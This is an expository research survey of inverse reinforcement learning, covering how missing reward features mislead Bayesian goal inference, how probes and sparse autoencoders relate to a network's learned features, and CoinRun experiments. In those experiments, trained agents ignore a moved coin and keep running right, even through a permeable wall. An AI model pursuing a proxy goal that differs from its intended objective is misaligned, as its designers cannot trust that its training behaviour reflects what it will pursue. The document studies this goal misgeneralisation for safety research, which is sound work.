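# When a trained agent's concepts differ from the features used to describe its goals

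## Why inferring a goal requires a list of features

Goal inference means trying to work out what an agent is pursuing by watching what it does. In machine learning, the usual method is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which uses a record of behaviour to look for a reward function, a rule that scores situations, under which the behaviour makes sense. Researchers developed IRL mainly to learn from people, such as taxi drivers choosing roads or someone showing a robot arm how to carry a cup. The same mathematics applies when the agent is a trained neural network. AI safety researchers are particularly interested in that case because rewarding a network for one thing during training does not guarantee that the network will pursue it.

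To infer an agent's goal, an investigator must first choose a list of features for describing it. If the list includes distance to a coin but not distance to the right-hand wall, she will never conclude that the agent is heading for the wall, however much behaviour she records. Neural networks add a further difficulty, because the internal representations they learn in training may not match anything on the list.

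### From reward to behaviour and back

In reinforcement learning, an agent in state s takes an action a, moves to a new state and receives a number, the reward. Its policy π gives the probability of each available action in each state. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected sum of rewards, with later rewards usually counting for less. In chess the reward is easy to write down, as Rawat and Rust (2026) note in their survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. There is no equally obvious reward for cleaning a table well.

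IRL goes the other way, from behaviour to reward. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set it up in a form that is still standard. They describe each state by k measurable properties, φ(s) = (φ₁(s), …, φₖ(s)), and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of them:

r(s) = w·φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s)

In their highway driving example, one property might record whether the car has just hit another car, and a second whether it is in the middle lane. The weights w set the trade-offs between them. Each property φᵢ is a reward feature, the whole list φ is the feature vocabulary, and the reward functions an investigator can reach by varying w make up the reward hypothesis space.

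Let μ(π) list the average discounted total of each feature under a policy π. Because the reward is a weighted sum of the features, the policy's value is w·μ(π), and two policies with the same feature totals have the same value for every possible w. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm uses this fact to perform about as well as an expert without learning w, by finding a policy whose totals match the expert's. This is useful for making a car drive well, but less useful for finding out what the driver wanted, since Abbeel and Ng say that their method need not recover the true reward.

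Real behaviour is also imperfect, so an investigator needs some model of how an agent with a given reward makes mistakes. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the probability of a whole route grow exponentially with its reward. A common variant does the same for single actions:

P(a | s, w) = exp(β Q_w(s, a)) / Σ_a′ exp(β Q_w(s, a′))

Q_w(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards, and β sets how reliably it picks the best action. At β = 0 the agent picks at random, and when β is large it almost always picks the best action. With β = 1 and two actions, one worth 2 more than the other, the agent takes the better one about 88% of the time.

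Ziebart and colleagues applied their version to more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers. They used 22 features, such as miles of interstate, miles of local road and number of hard left turns. On trips not used for fitting, the model's most likely route shared 79% of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 72% for a model that predicted the fastest route. In the noisy-choice model, the remaining mismatch counts as error. Rawat and Rust explain that economists who use nearly the same formula instead allow that the chooser may be responding perfectly well to things the observer cannot see. For example, a driver who avoids a street because of its potholes looks erratic if the observer's list has no feature for potholes.

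The Bayesian version keeps every candidate reward in play and assigns each a probability. The investigator starts with a prior P(w), her beliefs about the weights before seeing anything. The noisy-choice model supplies the likelihood P(D | w), the probability of the recorded behaviour D if w were the true weights. Bayes' theorem combines them into the posterior:

P(w | D) ∝ P(D | w) P(w)

Ramachandran and Amir introduced this approach in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), with a prior over the reward of each state. Later work, such as *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026), often puts the prior on the weights instead. The posterior rarely has a closed form, so *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and most other work in this line approximate it.

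In an invented example, a robot arm can carry a cup around a laptop or over it. Under one hypothesis, the arm is rewarded for avoiding the laptop, which makes the detour worth 2 more than the direct path. Under the other, the arm is indifferent. Each hypothesis has a prior of one half, and β = 1. One observed detour raises the probability of the first hypothesis to about 64%, and five in a row raise it to about 94%. If the arm was really keeping away from a person sitting behind the laptop, the laptop hypothesis would still get about 94%, because avoiding the person was not on the list of hypotheses.

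The agent need not be human. Ramachandran and Amir already allowed that the observed expert might have learned its policy by reinforcement learning. *IR³* (2026) uses a method related to Ziebart's to reconstruct the reward behind language models trained on human feedback, while acknowledging that several reward functions can produce the same policy.

### Could an investigator do without the list?

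In a small, finite world, it is possible to drop the features and give every state its own reward. Ng and Russell (2000) did this for finite state spaces in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, likewise consider every reward function that a finite set of states and actions allows. A table of rewards for each state is still a feature vocabulary, with one on-off feature per state, and it can represent any assignment of rewards to those states.

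A table with a separate reward for each state also explains very little, and it can be very large. The Pittsburgh road network had over 300,000 segments, and a robot's camera can produce far too many images to list. Worse, the table contains no information about states the agent never visited. A weight on distance to the laptop, learned in one kitchen, still applies in the next kitchen, while a reward attached to one exact arrangement of objects doesn't.

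Many different rewards can also explain the same behaviour. Suppose the reward may depend on both state and action, in a world of 10 states with 4 actions each. The reward table has 40 unknowns, but a complete description of the policy contains only 30 independent numbers, since the four probabilities in each state must sum to one. Rawat and Rust give an extreme example, in which the reward of each action equals the logarithm of the probability with which the agent takes it. Under a noisy-choice model, this reward fits any behaviour perfectly, but it only restates that behaviour. Other rewards fit equally well and can predict different behaviour once the environment changes, which is a problem for anyone who wants to know what a network will do outside its training conditions.

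The investigator therefore restricts the candidate rewards, usually with a list of features. She could replace the weighted sum of features with a more flexible function, but the more rewards that function can express, the closer she gets to the unrestricted table, which allows too many answers. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) notes that people may write the features by hand, learn them from data or have a language model propose them, and that the choice is critical to which rewards a robot can learn.

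### What the list leaves out

Sometimes the list of features omits what a person cares about. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) describes a woman who pushes a robot arm because she wants it to stay farther from her. The robot's features include distance to the table but not distance to people. Her push happens to change the arm's height, so the robot learns to move closer to the table.

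In other cases the features include every relevant variable, but their sum cannot express the true reward. *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower* (2026) includes a test in which the true reward depends on products of two different state variables, while the learner may use only the square of each one. The paper concludes that in continuous environments the recovered reward is "only as good as the chosen basis", where the basis is the set of features in the sum.

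A feature can also be on the list but go unmeasured. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which Alice tunes a flight-shopping agent until it picks the right flight. She forgets to penalise overnight flights because the agent never wrongly chose one while she was watching, and the next time it shops, it buys a cheap overnight flight.

Abbeel and Ng bound how much performance their algorithm can lose when the list of features is incomplete. If the true reward equals w·φ(s) plus a leftover term, the algorithm falls short of the expert by an amount that grows only in proportion to the largest value of that term. But this guarantee concerns performance, and an investigator who does not know the true reward cannot check how large the leftover term is. Abbeel and Ng note in a footnote that what people maximise when driving may be personal happiness,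 which is hard to express as a function of road states.

Adding a few extra features seems harmless. In the same 2026 tests, the learner still beat its baseline when given two or five irrelevant ones. But *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) argues that no list is sure to cover everything a person might care about, and that a richer list makes an omission harder to notice because some hypothesis it allows will fit almost any behaviour for a while.

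One of their experiments shows how easily this happens even with a short list. Twelve participants guided a robot arm from a shelf to a table while keeping its coffee cup away from their own bodies. The robot's list of features contained only efficiency, closeness to the table and distance from a laptop. From one starting position, some participants' paths stayed clear of both the body and the laptop, and the robot inferred with high confidence that these participants wanted it to avoid the laptop. Other participants' paths passed close to the laptop, and the robot rightly drew no firm conclusion from them.

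If everyone had taken the first kind of path, the data could not have distinguished the two readings. Two concepts are in training-distribution agreement when they match on every situation in the training data but differ on at least one situation outside it. No amount of behaviour recorded in training can then show which of the two an agent is following.

Goal misgeneralisation happens when an agent remains competent under new conditions but pursues something other than its intended objective, which is what its designers rewarded. Its behavioural objective, the goal its behaviour suggests, seemed to match the intended one throughout training. For example, one agent learned the video game CoinRun with the coin always at the end of the level. It later ran past coins placed elsewhere.

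### Features inside the network

So far, "feature" has meant something an investigator measures about a situation, such as the distance in centimetres between a gripper and a laptop. She can specify it without looking inside the agent. A learned feature is a property that the network has learned to encode during training. A network may learn features that no investigator thought to list, and may not learn some of the ones she did list.

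When an input passes through a network, each layer computes a long list of d numbers, its activations, which we can picture as a point h in d-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a vector v of length one, and v·h measures how far the point lies along it. Researchers look for learned features among directions because single coordinates seldom have a clean meaning. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents many more quantities than it has coordinates, so each coordinate carries a mixture of them (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026, *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*).

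The simplest way to look for a particular property is a linear probe. The investigator collects activations, labels each one according to whether, say, the gripper is holding the bowl, and fits a direction v and a constant c so that v·h + c predicts the label for activation h. If the probe does well on fresh examples, the activations contain the information in an easily readable form, but the network may not use it. The investigator also has to think of the property before probing for it.

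To find out whether the network uses a direction, researchers change the activations h while the network is running and observe the effect on the output. They can add a multiple of v, remove the component along v, or hold that component at a fixed high value. Ahmed and colleagues did this with OpenVLA, a model that controls a robot from camera images and written instructions. They clamped single learned features that they had linked to movements, such as the arm going down. For twelve of fourteen such movements, clamping raised the share of steps on which the arm moved that way from 0–25% to 92–100%. Clamping random features equally hard had no such effect. This is good evidence that the linked features help produce the movements, but it is not yet evidence about goals, because a feature may make the arm go down without being something the policy pursues.

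A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds directions without labels. It is a small network that researchers train to rebuild activations from a few ingredients out of a large stock:

f = σ(W_enc h + b)

ĥ = D f + b′

The first line, the encoder, turns the activations h into a code f with m entries, where m is larger than d. The function σ commonly sets negative numbers to zero, so that an entry can be fully off. The second line, the decoder, rebuilds the activations as ĥ by adding up columns of the matrix D, each weighted by its entry in f. The columns have a fixed length, because otherwise training could shrink the code and stretch the columns to make up for it. W_enc, D, b and b′ are all learned, by minimising

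L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ |fᵢ|

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalises activity in the code, so a larger λ leaves fewer entries active. An SAE latent is one entry of the code, together with its direction in D and its strength on a given input.

Such a code may help an investigator distinguish between explanations that fit the same behaviour. Ahmed and colleagues give the example of a gripper that closes before it reaches a bowl. An observer can't tell from the behaviour alone whether the policy misjudged where the bowl was or decided to close too soon. If the latent for an upcoming closure is on while the latent for being near the bowl is off, they diagnose a premature decision.

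The SAE itself needed no list of concepts, but interpreting its output still required one. Ahmed and colleagues fixed their list before examining any activations. They named a latent only if one of the listed concepts was true almost every time the latent fired, and they left unnamed latents out of their failure monitor.

Suppose a network's goal is some function g of its activations h(s) in situation s. The central question is whether there are weights w for which w·φ(s) equals g(h(s)) in every situation, or only in those that occurred in training. In the second case, the investigator's description will look right until conditions change. The alternative is to use the network's latents as the reward features, so that r(s) = w·f(h(s)). This reward would score a situation by how the network represents it, even when that representation is mistaken, which is arguably what a description of the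 network's goal should do.

That proposal needs latents that keep their meaning across situations. In earlier work that Ahmed and colleagues discuss, Swann and colleagues found that most latents in two robot policies fired only in a narrow set of episodes or scenes. At most one in ten was general, and in OpenVLA fewer than one in two hundred were. Ahmed and colleagues blame how that SAE was fitted and report many general latents with a different procedure. If fitting choices matter that much, it is far from obvious that SAE latents are canonical, meaning that they form a unique and complete set of units that any adequate method would recover.

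## What a Bayesian observer concludes when the right feature is missing

If none of an observer's hypotheses mentions what the agent is pursuing, the evidence can make her nearly certain of one false conclusion, and more evidence can then make her nearly certain of another. This happens in the invented example below, which includes the full arithmetic.

### An agent that follows the red channel

A digital image stores a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel. Yellow on a screen is red plus green, so a yellow object is bright in the red channel and a pure green one is dark there. Suppose an agent in a maze always goes to whatever is brightest in the red channel. Some real maze agents have similarly followed colour over shape. The observer has a single reward feature, "is a line", which equals 1 for a line and 0 for anything else, including an empty corridor. She gives weights of +1,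 0 and −1 a prior of one third each and uses the noisy-choice model with β = 2.

The agent first chooses ten times between a yellow line and nothing, and takes the line every time. If it likes lines (weight +1), each of these choices has probability e²/(e² + 1), or 0.881. If it is indifferent (weight 0), each has probability 0.5. The likelihood ratio is 1.76 for each choice and about 288 for all ten. The observer now assigns 99.7% probability to the hypothesis that the agent likes lines.

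The agent then chooses ten times between a yellow gem and a green line, and takes the gem every time. An agent that seeks lines would take the gem by mistake with probability 0.119 on each choice.

| Hypothesis | Yellow line over nothing | Yellow gem over green line | All twenty choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes lines (+1) | 0.881 | 0.119 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Indifferent (0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
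| Dislikes lines (−1) | 0.119 | 0.881 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Likes red, ignores lines | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.079 |

After all twenty choices, the evidence favors indifference over line-seeking by about 5,900 to 1, and over line-avoidance by the same ratio. The observer assigns a 99.97% probability to the agent having no preference, even though the agent followed one simple rule in every choice.

If her list also includes "red", the hypothesis in the last row is favored over indifference by about 83,000 to 1. When she considers all nine combinations of weights on the two features, she gives that hypothesis a probability of 98%. Nearly all of the remaining 2% goes to the hypotheses that the agent likes red and also either likes or dislikes lines.

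The longer list would also have helped her earlier. After only the first ten choices, she would have assigned 20% to liking only lines, 20% to liking only red, and 60% to liking both, which predicts those choices most strongly. She could have seen from that posterior that the choices did not yet distinguish the two features. With the shorter list, the same ten choices made her 99.7% sure about lines.

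### Why more data does not fix it

The behaviour of the example follows from a general result. Let P₀ be the distribution that the data really come from, and P_a the distribution that hypothesis a predicts. The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how badly a predicts the data:

D(P₀ ‖ P_a) = Σ_x P₀(x) ln [P₀(x) / P_a(x)]

The Kullback–Leibler divergence D(P ‖ Q) is zero only when the two distributions match. With independent observations, the log odds of a over b grow on average by D(P₀ ‖ P_b) − D(P₀ ‖ P_a) per observation, so the odds in favor of the hypothesis with the smallest divergence grow exponentially, even if that hypothesis is false. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, proved a version of this for very large families of hypotheses. They showed that the posterior concentrates near the closest hypothesis if the prior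 puts enough weight near it and the family is not too complex.

The closest hypothesis depends on which situations the observer records. Suppose a share p of the choices are between a yellow line and nothing, and the rest are between a yellow gem and a green line. The red-channel agent always chooses the same way in each situation, so a hypothesis's divergence is the average of −ln(the probability it gives to each of the agent's choices). This comes to 2.13 − 2p for liking lines, 0.69 for indifference and 0.13 + 2p for disliking them. For the same agent, the observer therefore becomes certain that it likes lines when p is above about 72%, that it dislikes them when p is below about 28%, and that it does not care in between.

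Misspecification can be harmless. Kleijn and van der Vaart show that a Bayesian who fits a curve while wrongly assuming normally distributed errors can still recover the right curve. The closest hypothesis is wrong only about the error distribution, which the statistician did not need to know. An observer with a missing reward feature has no such assurance, because her misspecification concerns the goal, which is what she wants to learn.

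She also can't tell from her confidence that a feature is missing. A posterior compares hypotheses only with one another, because Bayes' theorem divides by the probability of the data, which removes the information about overall fit. *The Bayesian Way* (Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes, 2025) identifies that denominator with the prior predictive distribution, which averages the hypotheses' predictions over the prior. The twenty choices have a probability of about 3 in 10 million under the short list and 9 in 1,000 under the long one, yet the short list gives the more confident posterior, 99.97% against 98%.

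The observer could notice the problem without having thought of red. An indifferent agent would choose the same way in all ten cases of each kind only about once in 262,000 runs. Such consistency is a strong sign that something is wrong with her hypotheses, though she cannot tell from it which feature to add.

Inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017, leaves the same gap. It treats the reward that a designer wrote as evidence about the reward she wanted. As Bobu and colleagues summarise it, the method assumes that the written reward produces roughly the right behaviour in the environments it was written for. If a designer rewards "line" in mazes where the only object is a yellow line, the method can keep open the possibility that she wanted the agent to seek red, but only if "red" is one of the features, because it assumes that the reward she wanted is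 in the reward hypothesis space.

### A robot that notices when nothing fits

Bobu and colleagues address this by having the robot infer β instead of fixing it in advance. If a person's behaviour looks nearly random under every hypothesis on the list, the list is probably missing something. In the cup-carrying experiments, their robot assigned probabilities to combinations of 19 weightings of its three features and nine values of β, from 0.01 to 100.

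When twelve people demonstrated how to keep the cup away from the laptop, which was a listed feature, the observer inferred the right weights with a high β from ten of the demonstrations. When they demonstrated how to keep it away from their bodies, which was not a listed feature, the posterior spread over all the weightings at the lowest values of β. The exception was the starting position from which some paths avoided both the body and the laptop.

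The red-channel example has the same weakness. Over the first ten choices, the likelihood of the line-seeking hypothesis increases with β, so an observer who estimates β sees no sign that a feature is missing. Only the gem choices push the estimate towards zero. A low estimate can therefore reveal the missing feature only if the data include choices where the listed feature and the true one disagree, and there are none when the two agree across the training distribution.

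This warning can also appear when no feature is missing. The robot's table feature added up the cup's distance from the table along the whole path, so the ideal path dropped straight to the tabletop and slid along it. People lowered the cup gradually instead. As a result, a single demonstration gave no clear answer, although all twelve together did. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of how people choose.

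They also built a version fast enough to use while a person is pushing the arm. It estimates β from how efficient the push was:

β̂ = k / [2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)]

Here u is the actual push, u* is the smallest push that would have changed the listed features by the same amount, k is the number of dimensions of the push, and λ sets the penalty on effort. Someone who twists the cup upright may lower it slightly by accident. This is an inefficient way to lower the cup, so β̂ is small and the robot hardly changes its weights.

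Twelve new participants tried this version and one with a fixed β on four tasks. The feature they had to correct was on the robot's list in two tasks and missing in the other two. When the feature was missing, estimating β brought the robot's path significantly closer to the desired one, as measured by its features (p = 0.001). When it was present, the two versions performed about equally. Participants reported less unintended learning with the new version, but did not rate it better at completing the task or at understanding what they wanted. This is to be expected, since the robot had learned to disregard corrections it could not interpret but still had no way to represent what people were asking for.

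### Teaching the missing feature

Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, take the next step. When β̂ falls below a threshold, the robot asks the person to teach it a new feature. She does this by moving the arm from a place where the feature is strong to one where it is weak, for instance from directly above the laptop outwards. Each earlier position on the path should score higher than each later one, so a path of 31 positions supplies 465 ordered pairs. A small neural network φ learns from these pairs, using the formula

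P(s scores higher than s′) = exp φ(s) / [exp φ(s) + exp φ(s′)]

An expert taught the robot six features in this way, and the researchers tested them on 10,000 positions the arm could reach, many far from the teaching paths. The robot learned distance to the table and distance from the laptop well after only four paths each. It needed more paths to learn a more complicated feature, which penalised passing over or between two objects. Twelve novices, all with technical backgrounds, then taught three features by dragging a simulated arm with a cursor. The errors in the features they taught were much closer to the expert's than to those of an untrained network.

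The procedure assumes that a person who corrects a robot knows what she is correcting, as Bobu and colleagues state in a footnote. It works because she can then go back and demonstrate that one property separately from everything else. An investigator cannot ask a trained network for such a demonstration. If none of her features explains the network's behaviour, she has to guess the missing one or look for it in the network's activations.

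### What the misspecification theorems cover

Skalse and Abate worked out exactly which mistakes IRL can tolerate about how a reward produces behaviour, which is a different kind of mistake from missing a feature. Suppose a true reward R* produces behaviour through a process g. The learner assumes a different process f and, given unlimited data, settles on a reward R_H for which f(R_H) = g(R*). The assumption f is robust to g if R_H is always equivalent to R*. Equivalence can mean that both rewards have the same optimal policies or, more strictly, that they rank all policies in the same order.

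The noisy-choice model recovers the right optimal policies as long as the real agent takes every action with some probability and its best actions most often. It recovers the full ranking of policies only if β is the only thing it gets wrong. A learner that assumes perfectly optimal behaviour has neither guarantee if its model of the agent is wrong in any way. None of the standard models guarantees even the right optimal policies if the learner has the wrong discount rate or the wrong account of how actions change the environment.

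These are all mistakes about how a reward turns into behaviour. The main theorems allow every possible reward function, so no reward is missing. Skalse and Abate extend them to restricted sets, such as rewards that are linear in some features, but only if the true reward is in the set and the behaviour is possible under the learner's model. The red-channel agent meets neither condition. Its reward is not a multiple of "is a line", and no weight on lines makes an agent prefer both yellow lines to nothing and yellow gems to green lines.

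They also remark that if the true reward lies in the restricted set with probability 1 − δ, a suitable learner is right with at least that probability. For an investigator with a feature list, δ is the probability that the list omits something that matters, and the theorem gives her no way to estimate it.

In a longer treatment, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) again concentrate on wrong models of behaviour. They also mention work by Freedman and colleagues on choice-set misspecification, in which the observer is wrong about the options the agent had, and report that the effects can be catastrophic. This could happen in the maze if the green line were behind glass and the agent could reach only the gem. Its ten gem choices would then carry no information about lines. An observer who overlooked the glass and saw only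 those ten choices would conclude, by 288 to 1 over indifference, that the agent dislikes lines, even if her feature list were perfect.

### When every possible goal is a square

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, needed to distinguish goal misgeneralisation from a plain loss of competence. They adapted a test by Orseau and colleagues that compares two explanations of a path τ. The first treats whatever produced the path as an agent with some reward R. The second treats it as a device d, a fixed rule for reacting to what is in front of it:

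p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d)

The priors η are uniform. In a 20-by-20 grid, each candidate reward is 1 on one square and 0 elsewhere, so every goal has the form "reach square s". The researchers added one more candidate reward, which follows the intended goal wherever it moves. A device registers only whether the cell ahead is empty, a wall, the start or the goal, and responds with a fixed move. The goal and device explanations both allow for some random moves.

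Langosco and colleagues generated four kinds of path with explicit rules, without training a network. A lower score in the middle columns means a better explanation.

| Path | −log p_agent | −log p_device | Probability of "agent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in its training position | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal has moved, goes to the old position | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Start has moved, wanders at random | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
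| Reaches the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The test sorts these paths correctly. In the second row, the scores favour an agent over a device by about 8 million to 1, even though the path misses the intended goal. However, the unintended goal in that row, "reach the old square", is one of the candidates.

"Move right" is not one of the features available for describing goals, and a rough calculation suggests that the test would report that an agent with this goal has none. If the agent walks right along its row in an empty grid until it reaches the last column, the best-fitting goal is the square where it stops, which is one of about 400 candidates. The best-fitting rule is to move right whenever the cell ahead is empty, and a quarter of all devices follow that rule. Both explanations predict the individual steps equally well, so the device explanation is favored by about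 100 to 1. Even if every square in the last column fitted just as well, it would still be favored by 5 to 1.

In a grid with obstacles, a rule that registers only the next cell would fail, and the agent explanation would probably score higher. The inferred goal would then be the square where the agent stopped, which would be different for each starting row. An investigator might notice the pattern by comparing these squares, but the test could not return that pattern as an answer. Langosco and colleagues say a useful prior over objectives is generally hard to define, and the calculation soon becomes intractable in large environments.

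### Would a neural reward function solve the problem?

Many researchers now train a neural network to compute the reward directly from pixels or positions instead of choosing reward features by hand. This can avoid missing features only if the network receives the raw input. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues point out that if it receives only a fixed list of features, the list limits which rewards it can learn, however flexible the network is.

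A network that takes pixels as input could represent the red-channel agent's true reward, but it could also represent many other rewards that fit the twenty choices. The agent might be seeking the brightest object overall, since yellow lights two channels and green only one, or yellow objects in particular. Offering it a red gem and a cyan one would distinguish a preference for red from a preference for overall brightness, because cyan lights two channels, neither of them red. But an observer is unlikely to think of that test unless she already suspects that colour channels matter.

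Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues compared the two approaches on the robot arm. In each of three tasks, the true reward combined one feature the robot already had with one it lacked. One method learned the missing feature from up to ten teaching paths, then used corrections to set its weight. The other trained a neural reward on up to ten complete demonstrations, using the positions of all the joints and objects together with the features the robot already had. The first method came closer to the true reward at every amount of data, and the neural reward did not improve consistently with more demonstrations. The researchers acknowledge that far more data might have closed the gap.

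The first version of the study, *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020), tested only cases with one missing feature. The later paper also had the robot learn whole rewards from scratch. The neural reward eventually learned the simplest of these, which depended only on distance to the table. When novices taught all the features in the simulator, those features no longer gave a reliable advantage. Flexible rewards can therefore work, especially if the reward to be learned is simple or the alternative is a set of badly taught features.

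Even if a neural reward correctly predicts the agent's choices in new situations, the investigator still does not know what the agent wants. The reward is a function with thousands of learned weights that gives each image a score. To describe in words what it rewards, she would have to find and name the features inside it, which is her original problem again in a second network.

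## A CoinRun agent with a "coin" feature that does not pursue coins

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, avoids lava, buzzsaws and moving enemies, and collects a coin at the right-hand end. A program generates each level at random, and the coin is the only source of reward. In 2020, a team led by Jacob Hilton examined a network that played the game well and labelled some of its internal features by hand. They labelled one feature "Coin", and seeing a coin usually raised the network's estimate of its chances of success. When Langosco and colleagues later moved the coin, this network mostly ran past it to the end of the level, as their own agents did. So an investigator can consider the right concept, find a feature in the network that seems to match it, and still be wrong about what the network pursues.

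### Labelling the directions in one layer

Hilton's network takes one 64-by-64-pixel image at a time as input and has no memory. It has five convolutional layers, which apply the same small pattern detectors at every position in the image, followed by several ordinary layers. It outputs a policy over nine actions and a value function, which estimates future reward as a single number. Because the coin is the only reward, the value is roughly the probability of finishing the level, reduced slightly for each step needed to finish it. After about 2 billion steps of training, the network failed about one level in 200.

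The team concentrated on the third convolutional layer, where they found the features easiest to interpret. At each position in the image, this layer computes 32 numbers, one per channel. To see which of them mattered, the team used attribution, which divides an output among the activations that produced it. If F(a) is the value estimate as a function of the layer's activations a, then

attribution = a ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∇F(αa) dα

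where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The entries add up to F(a) − F(0). The integral averages the slope of F on the way from zero to a, which matters when an effect levels off. Suppose there is one activation, F(a) is the smaller of a and 1, and a = 2. The slope at 2 is zero, so multiplying the slope there by the activation would give it no credit. The average slope between 0 and 2 is 0.5, which gives 0.5 × 2 = 1, the whole effect.

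The team collected attributions from a few thousand images in a table M, with a row for each position in each image and a column for each channel. Attributions can be negative, so they put the positive and negative parts in separate rows. They then applied non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates M as a product WH, where W and H have no negative entries. Each row of H is a direction in the layer, and W records how strongly each position shows it. Because the directions can add but not cancel, each one often corresponds to a recognisable part of the image.

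The researchers labeled each direction by looking at the image patches that activated it most. Besides "Coin", the labels included "Buzzsaw obstacle" and "Enemy moving left". The coin direction usually had positive attribution. In one case, the network apparently mistook a yellow-brown curve in the background, next to a wall, for a coin, and the value estimate rose from 95% to 98% for a single step.

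The team tested two labels by editing the network. To blind it to a direction v, they multiplied the next layer's weights by

P = I − vvᵀ/‖v‖²

which removes the component along v. Over 10,000 levels, removing the buzzsaw direction raised the share of levels lost to buzzsaws from 0.37% to 12.76%, with no measurable effect on other failures. Removing the direction for left-moving enemies raised losses to them from 0.16% to 4.69%. The policy therefore used both directions to avoid hazards. But when the team made the buzzsaws invisible, the unedited network lost 32.20% of levels to them. The edit had produced only about 39% of that increase, so the network must have had other ways of detecting buzzsaws. Repeating the edit never removed more than about half of its ability to see them without damaging other skills.

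The coin direction got no such test, and ordinary levels would have revealed little, since an agent that runs to the end of the level collects the coin whether or not it detects it. The direction's positive attribution is also weak evidence about goals. The value function predicts success, and in every training level a visible coin meant that the end was near, so a good predictor should use the coin as a cue whether or not the agent is pursuing it.

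Long walls were an equally good cue, because they also appeared at the end of every level. As Hilton's team pointed out, if seeing the end of a level should raise the value by 2 percentage points, the network can add 1 for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Training hardly distinguishes between these two solutions. The coin direction also responded strongly to a square in the corner of the screen that turned white when the character was moving right at full speed.

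### Moving the coin

Langosco and colleagues trained their agents on a newer version of CoinRun from Procgen, a collection of randomly generated games. The agents trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, all with the coin at the right-hand end. In the test levels, the coin was at a random place the agent could reach. The agents still avoided obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin unless they happened to run into it.

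The researchers also repeated Hilton's analysis in the modified game. The value function generally no longer gave the coin positive attribution. Several directions now responded to coins instead of one clean direction, and some of these also responded to buzzsaws and others to coloured ground. The researchers called these results somewhat inconclusive. The network was sensitive to coins in some way, but this seemed to depend on where the coin was.

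A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) used a different training algorithm and a network with memory, and again produced agents that ran to the end. In a test similar to the missing coin edit, the coin was made invisible, and an agent trained with the coin at the end earned almost the same reward as when the coin was visible. The agent therefore probably collected coins only when it happened to hit them on its way right.

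### The actor and the critic learn different proxies

Langosco's agents, like Hilton's, have a policy and a value function, usually called the actor and the critic. In training, the actor becomes more likely to repeat actions that turned out better than the critic predicted. When the agent plays, only the actor chooses its actions, so the agent need not seek situations that the critic scores highly.

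Langosco and colleagues tested what the critic had learned by comparing its estimates on 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference at any stage. They also mapped which pixels most affected the estimates. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin, although they acknowledged that the maps alone could not rule out some role for the coin.

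They then made the end wall permeable. The critic's value estimate typically peaked just before the wall, so an agent trying to reach the states its critic scored highest should have stopped there, or gone back after passing through. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it kept moving right and went through. The actor's behavioural objective was closer to "move right", which matched neither the critic's value estimates nor the intended objective of reaching the coin, and the critic's estimates did not match the intended objective either.

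The difference makes sense given what each part has to learn. No training level let the agent go past the wall, so "move right" and "go to the wall" required the same actions. The critic, however, had to estimate how soon the reward would come, and a nearby end wall was a strong sign that the reward was close. In these experiments, each step of delay multiplied the reward's value by 0.999, so a certain reward 100 steps away was worth about 90% of its full value, and one 10 steps away about 99%.

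Saying that an agent "has a concept of the coin" is therefore too vague. An investigator needs to specify where in the network the concept is and which output uses it. If she uses learned features as a reward basis and fits the weights to the critic's output, she may conclude that the agent wants to be at the wall. The actor's behavior at a permeable wall would contradict that conclusion.

Later work supports the idea that actors and critics need different information. Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, trained Procgen agents whose actor and critic had separate networks. The actor's representation contained 20% less information about which training level the agent was in than a shared representation did, and the critic's contained 35% more. The agent's last action was easier to infer from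 the actor's representation than from a shared one, and harder to infer from the critic's. Langosco's actor and critic, however, shared most of their network, so their different proxies must come from the later layers or from how those layers use the shared features.

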